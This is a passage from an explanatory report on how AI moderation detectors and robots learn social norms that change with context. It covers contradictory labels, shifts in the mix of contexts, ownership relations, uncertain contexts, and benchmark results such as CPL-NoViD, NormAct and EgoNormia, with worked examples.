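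NormGym could test this if the café switched its ban from the bottom door to the right door after 100 steps. An agent that learns mainly from its own violations would probably discover the new ban the first time it left through the right door. It might never discover that the bottom door is allowed again, because it would have no reason to try it. Other agents would be using that door without getting a red X, but the models in NormGym learned almost nothing from seeing others act without a sanction.

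## Why does a judgement learned in one context fail in another?

Even when a community's norms stay the same, an act can be fine in one context and a violation in another. Context here means the circumstances that affect the judgement: who acts, where, towards whom and after what. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes somebody in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when one mug is clean and two contain leftover coffee. Handing over a dirty mug breaks a norm if the task is to serve drinks, but the person wants the dirty mugs if the task is to clean up. A robot that had learned only from serving drinks would wrongly bring the clean mug during a clean-up.

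### Four explanations for a contradictory label

After a detector has learned that a phrase is acceptable, a member may mark a message containing it as a violation. The community may have changed its view, the context may differ, members may disagree with one another, or the label may be wrong, and each explanation calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Typical pattern in the labels | Response |
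|---|---|---|
| The community changed its view | Similar messages get a new label after a certain date, whoever labels them | Give old labels less weight or discard them |
| The context differs | Labels agree within each context but not between contexts | Record the context and keep both labels |
| Members disagree | Different people label the same message differently | Keep a record of the split and leave such cases to people |
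| The label is wrong | One label stands alone, and its author would withdraw it on reflection | Correct or remove it |

One contradictory label fits all four explanations, so the system needs more evidence. Ten members could judge both the old message and the new one again, knowing the full circumstances of each. If they accept the old message and reject the new one, the context differs. If they accept both, the new label is probably a mistake, and if they split on both, the conflicting labels reflect disagreement among members. If they reject both, either the community has changed its view or the old label was wrong. Other labels from the same period should show which of these two happened.

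People can disagree even when the context is clear. Abrams and colleagues gave 210 people short scenarios with a task and several objects, and asked which object the speaker meant. The object the researchers expected was the most common choice, or tied for it, in only 51 of 120 scenarios. Where those 51 scenarios involved serving, 59% of answers named only the expected clean item, 33% named it along with others, and 8% left it out. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday requests would probably produce more agreement. Still, a system that treated every minority answer as an error would discard many sincere judgements.

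### When the mix of contexts shifts

A detector that doesn't record context can't distinguish a changed view from a changed context. Let x be the phrase, y the label and c the context. Like a pooled classifier, the detector learns an average violation rate for the phrase, here taken over contexts:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y, c|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) · p(c|x)

Here p(y|x, c) is how often the phrase is a violation in context c, and p(c|x) is that context's share of the messages containing the phrase. If the phrase is equally common in every context, p(c|x) equals p(c), the context's share of all messages, so

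p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x, c) · p(c)

These shares can change over time. In a hypothetical example, a detector serves a programming forum, where the phrase is a violation 2% of the time, and a general forum, where it is a violation 60% of the time.

| General forum's share of messages | Overall violation rate for the phrase |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 13.6% |
| 80% | 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 48.4% |

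The overall rate more than triples, although neither forum has changed its view. The detector cannot distinguish this from real drift. Resetting the classifier would discard examples that are still valid in both forums, and the new classifier would learn a rate of 48.4%, which is wrong for both.

Suppose the detector flags the phrase once the estimated rate passes 40%. Before the shift, it never flags the phrase, so it misses every violation in the general forum. After the shift, it flags every message containing the phrase. Of 1,000 such messages, 484 are now violations and 516 are false alarms, including 196 in the programming forum. A detector that took the forum into account would flag only the 800 messages in the general forum, missing four violations but avoiding those 196 false alarms.

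A shift in the mix of forums can also hide a real change in one of them. If the programming forum becomes stricter and its rate rises from 2% to 10%, while the general forum's share falls from 20% to about 7%, the overall rate stays at 13.6%.

Calculating the rate separately for each forum exposes both problems, but only for contexts that someone recorded. Within the general forum, the phrase might be a joke among regulars and an insult to newcomers. If more newcomers join, the forum's rate rises for the same reason as before.

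### How contexts activate norms

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 analysis of human norms, lists some of the things that can make up a context: the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. It reports that when people named what one is supposed to do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of these norms were specific to one scene. That figure probably overstates how often the same act changes status from one scene to another, because many acts, such as returning a library book, are only possible in one place.

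An agent could activate norms in two ways. It could work out which context it is in and then apply all the norms stored for that context. Or individual features of a situation could activate individual norms, so that the sight of someone else's phone activates the norm against touching it, in an office or a café. Relying on features should work better in unfamiliar places, but it can miss norms that depend on a combination of features. For example, applause after a speech is welcome at a wedding but usually out of place at a funeral. Recognising the whole context handles such combinations, but if the agent mistakes the context, it applies a whole set of wrong norms.

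Norms that apply in the same context can also conflict. People demand compliance more strongly for some norms than for others, and their words for prohibitions range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". An agent can therefore choose the action with the least serious violations. Suppose the norm of silence in a library has a strength of 0.4 and the norm of warning people about danger has a strength of 0.9. Someone who sees a visitor about to slip should call out, because staying silent would violate the stronger norm. A detector that recorded only the shout and the lack of any rebuke might infer that the norm of silence no longer applies in the library.

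The expected sanction also varies with context. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) introduces NormReact, a set of 450 everyday violations for which people judged how an observer would react and should react, depending on the observer's social distance and the violator's gender. An agent that learns from sanctions needs to know how such factors affect reactions. If friends tend not to rebuke each other, the absence of a rebuke between friends is weak evidence that no norm exists.

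### Adding the conversation to the prompt

The simplest way to represent context is to include it as text in the model's input. *CPL-NoViD* (He, May and Lerman, 2024) prompts T5, an older language model, with a subreddit's name, one of its rules, up to five preceding comments and the comment to be judged. The model is asked whether the last comment violates the rule, and training adjusts its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

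The dataset contains 52,000 Reddit conversations, 20,000 of which ended in a comment that moderators removed. Each of these is paired with up to two conversations from the same post that moderators left alone, so a model can't do well just by learning which subreddits have the most comments removed.

The F1 score, averaged over nine types of rule, was 75.9 without preceding comments, 77.5 with one and 78.2 with up to five, so the immediately preceding comment provided most of the benefit. A rival model, T5-LSTM, encodes the comments separately and combines them with a second network. It scored 77.8, and the difference from 78.2 could be chance, so it's unclear whether writing the comments into the prompt is better than encoding them separately.

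| Type of rule | F1 without preceding comments | F1 with up to five |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic comments | 73.1 | 78.6 |
| Trolling | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Spam | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Hate speech | 75.7 | 78.6 |
| Harassment | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Incivility | 80.6 | 80.4 |

Seeing the preceding conversation probably helped most with off-topic comments because nobody can recognise one without knowing the topic, while many insults are obvious on their own. He, May and Lerman also list hate speech among the violations for which context matters less, but its detection improved nearly as much as that of spam, which they say benefits substantially. Even the model without preceding comments was given the subreddit and the rule, so these figures don't measure how much knowing the community helps.

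To test transfer, the researchers removed one subreddit at a time from the training data and tested the model on that subreddit. The scores below are micro-F1, which is roughly the share of cases classified correctly.

| Subreddit left out of training | CPL-NoViD | T5-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| r/CanadaPolitics | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| r/LabourUK | 65.7 | 59.1 |
| r/classicwow (a computer game) | 82.6 | 85.3 |
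| r/Games | 79.1 | 70.1 |

CPL-NoViD did better on three of the four subreddits but scored poorly on r/LabourUK. About 62% of the conversations in the whole dataset contain no violation, so always answering "No" would do nearly as well on r/LabourUK if it has the same mix. All four subreddits are among the ten largest in the data. The researchers don't report how the model scores on them when it has trained on their comments, so the loss from leaving a community out is unknown.

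When one type of rule, those about content such as bans on spoilers or low-quality posts, was left out of the training data, F1 on those rules fell from 72.2 to 62.4. That is below the 66.5 scored by always choosing the more common answer. The prompt included the text of the rule, but "low quality" means different things in different subreddits, and the text alone doesn't explain which meaning applies.

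### Ownership and other relations

Some context doesn't appear in any conversation or image. For example, whether a robot may throw away a can depends on whether somebody owns it. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot that stores ownership as relations between people and objects, separately from its norms. One norm might forbid throwing away any object that has an owner. If the robot is 75% sure that Alexis owns a wallet, it is 75% sure that it must not throw the wallet away, and it refuses if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

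The separation lets one norm cover every object, including new ones, and the verdict changes with the owner without retraining. This was tested in a simulation with 20 blocks and three owners, where the robot had to learn three norms from examples of permitted and forbidden actions.

| Accuracy of the learned norms | Examples for every block | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knows who owns what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
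| Robot is unsure who owns what | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was permitted would score 58.3%. Uncertainty about ownership lowered scores by more than ten points when examples were plentiful but by less than three when they were scarce, because the shortage of examples was then the bigger problem.

If someone stops the robot from throwing away a block that it thought nobody owned, it also has to work out whether the block has an owner or there is a norm it doesn't know. Tan and colleagues have the robot look for new norms if more than 10% of the instructions so far conflict with its existing ones. Otherwise it keeps its norms and revises its beliefs about ownership. With 20 instructions, the robot doesn't look for a new norm until the third conflict, and a new norm about a rare act might never produce enough conflicts to start that search.

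The revision uses Bayes' theorem:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose that the only norm protects owned objects, that there is one possible owner, and that the robot gives a 20% chance that this person owns the block. P(forbidden) is then also 20%, so one instruction not to throw the block away raises the probability of ownership to 1 × 0.2/0.2, or 100%. If the robot allowed a 5% chance that somebody would forbid throwing away an unowned block, by mistake or because of another norm, the probability would rise to only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. Later evidence that the block has no owner could still lower it.

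The robot also accepts claims of ownership too readily. In a demonstration, it refuses to throw away one person's object when a second person asks, but obeys once the second person claims to be the sole owner. As with reports between agents, a claim is weaker evidence when the person making it benefits from being believed.

### When the agent is unsure of the context

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) attaches an interval [α, β] to every norm in every context. The lower bound α is the degree of belief that the evidence directly supports, and β is the highest degree that the evidence doesn't contradict. Unlike a single probability of 0.5, an interval can distinguish an agent that knows nothing about the norm, [0, 1], from one that has plenty of evidence from a divided community, [0.45, 0.55].

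After each observation d, the agent updates its belief in a norm N:

α_new = p₁ · α_old + p₂ · Bel(N|d)

β_new = p₁ · β_old + p₂ · Pl(N|d)

Bel(N|d) and Pl(N|d) are the lower and upper beliefs given the new observation, and p₁ and p₂ sum to 1. A larger p₂ makes the agent follow a change of view faster. The position of the interval reflects disagreement among members, and a separate weight for each source allows for unreliable labels. But that weight also reflects how reliably the agent identified the context, so the method can't fully distinguish a wrong label from a misidentified context.

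A test of the method used survey answers about what is permitted in a library and a boardroom. Two simulated agents moved from the library to the boardroom. Agent 1 always had its correct location, while Agent 2's estimate of its location was uncertain near the door.

| Action | Share of people who said it was permitted | Agent 1's interval | Agent 2's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
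| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

Agent 1's interval contained the true share for all ten norms with survey data. Agent 2's interval contained it for only four, and eight of its intervals were narrower than Agent 1's. Agent 2 had counted what it saw near the door as evidence about both rooms, which made it more confident and less accurate. These were single runs, but double counting would cause this problem in any run.

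Dividing each observation between the rooms, with shares that add up to 1, would stop the double counting. Some boardroom talk would still count towards the library, though. What the agent already knows about the norms could help it decide which room it is in:

p(c | x, y) ∝ p(c) · p(y | x, c)

If the surroundings fit the library and the boardroom equally well and somebody accepts talking, the chance that the room is the library is 0.42/(0.42 + 1.00), or 30%. The 2019 analysis suggests a similar approach, in which guesses about the context and guesses about the norms constrain each other. But when the library starts to allow talking, the agent may mistake it for the boardroom and miss the change. To detect a change of view, the agent should rely mainly on observations from places it can identify without using the norms.

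### Do current models notice the context?

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that plan a robot's actions follow unstated norms. In each of 550 simulated scenes, the model can reach its goal with or without violating a norm, for instance by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. Stating the norm raised compliance to 63.8%.

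The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The norm itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

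Describing the scene improved compliance almost as much as stating the norm, although the model could already see the scene. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble identifying relevant evidence than obtaining general norms. That is plausible, but people wrote the descriptions and chose which facts to include. For example, telling a model that a cup belongs to a colleague also hints that ownership matters. Nobody independently checked whether the five general norms were relevant, so a poor search could explain why they barely helped.

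The researchers trained a small model to write its own hints from the image, which raised compliance to 50.2%. The hints identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, so part of the selection can be automated.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real first-person videos and focuses on conflicts between norms, such as keeping a safe distance versus helping a hiker out of the mud. Models had to pick the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of the 1,853 questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Models newer than those tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, may do better. In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70% of errors came from faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

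Together, the two studies suggest that describing a scene helps when the description picks out the facts that matter to a norm. This may explain why their results seem to conflict. GPT-4o scored 39.8% on EgoNormia with the video but only 21.0% with a written description instead, and the model that wrote the description had not selected facts for their relevance to a norm. However, the two studies used different tasks and models.

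Past cases from similar contexts may also be more useful than general norms. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five most similar cases from their dataset, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Random cases raised it to only 41.3%, so most of the gain came from choosing similar cases.

Every annotator who labelled EgoNormia was from the United States, but the videos show a range of cultures, so a model that correctly applied the local norm in a video could be marked wrong. *Cultural Compass* (2026) describes a way to test how judgements depend on cultural context. The test varies whether a prompt names the country and includes control prompts to which the norm doesn't apply. The controls can expose a model that flags violations everywhere, which neither NormAct nor EgoNormia is built to measure.

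In group chats, the context includes what other members have just done. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put models into chats where scripted members follow a hidden norm and sanction breaches. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted significantly more than the open-weight models tested. NormGym kept the same norm in its unseen places, so it tested whether an agent could carry a norm over to a new place, but not whether the agent could notice that the norm no longer applied.

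### How finely to divide contexts

Defining contexts more narrowly fits a community's norms better but leaves fewer examples of each context. The 52,000 conversations used in CPL-NoViD come from 2,310 subreddits, an average of about 23 each. Dividing them again by the nine types of rule leaves an average of two or three per rule type in each subreddit. Most subreddits have even fewer, because a few large ones supply much of the data.

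Such small samples aren't enough to train a separate classifier. CPL-NoViD's average F1 was 53.9 with ten labelled examples for each type of rule and 59.9 with 50, both lower than the 62.6 scored by always choosing the more common answer. The published figures for 100 examples are identical to those for the full dataset, presumably by mistake, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples would be enough.

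A system can use its labelled data to decide whether to separate two contexts. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* studies whether people reason in a similar way when they infer that a norm applies to one group or to everyone. Suppose a phrase was a violation in none of ten messages in one forum and six of ten in another. If every violation rate is equally likely beforehand, these labels are about 32 times more likely under two separate rates than under a single shared rate. With counts of one and three, the labels would be slightly more likely under the shared rate, and the system should keep the forums together until it has more evidence.

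It can also avoid a strict choice by blending a forum's own record with the average of other forums:

estimated rate = (k + m · r) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of violations among the forum's n examples, r is the violation rate elsewhere, and m is the weight given to r, measured in examples. With m at 10 and r at 13.6%, a forum with three violations in five examples gets an estimate of 29%. A forum with 60 violations in 100 examples gets 56%, close to its own rate of 60%.

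The blend works least well for a small community with an unusual norm. Suppose a new forum removes every comment that thanks somebody, while other forums remove 2% of them. After five removals out of five, the estimated chance of removal is only 35%, and it doesn't pass 50% until the tenth. A moderator could prevent most of those early mistakes by writing the norm down, if the detector can read it.
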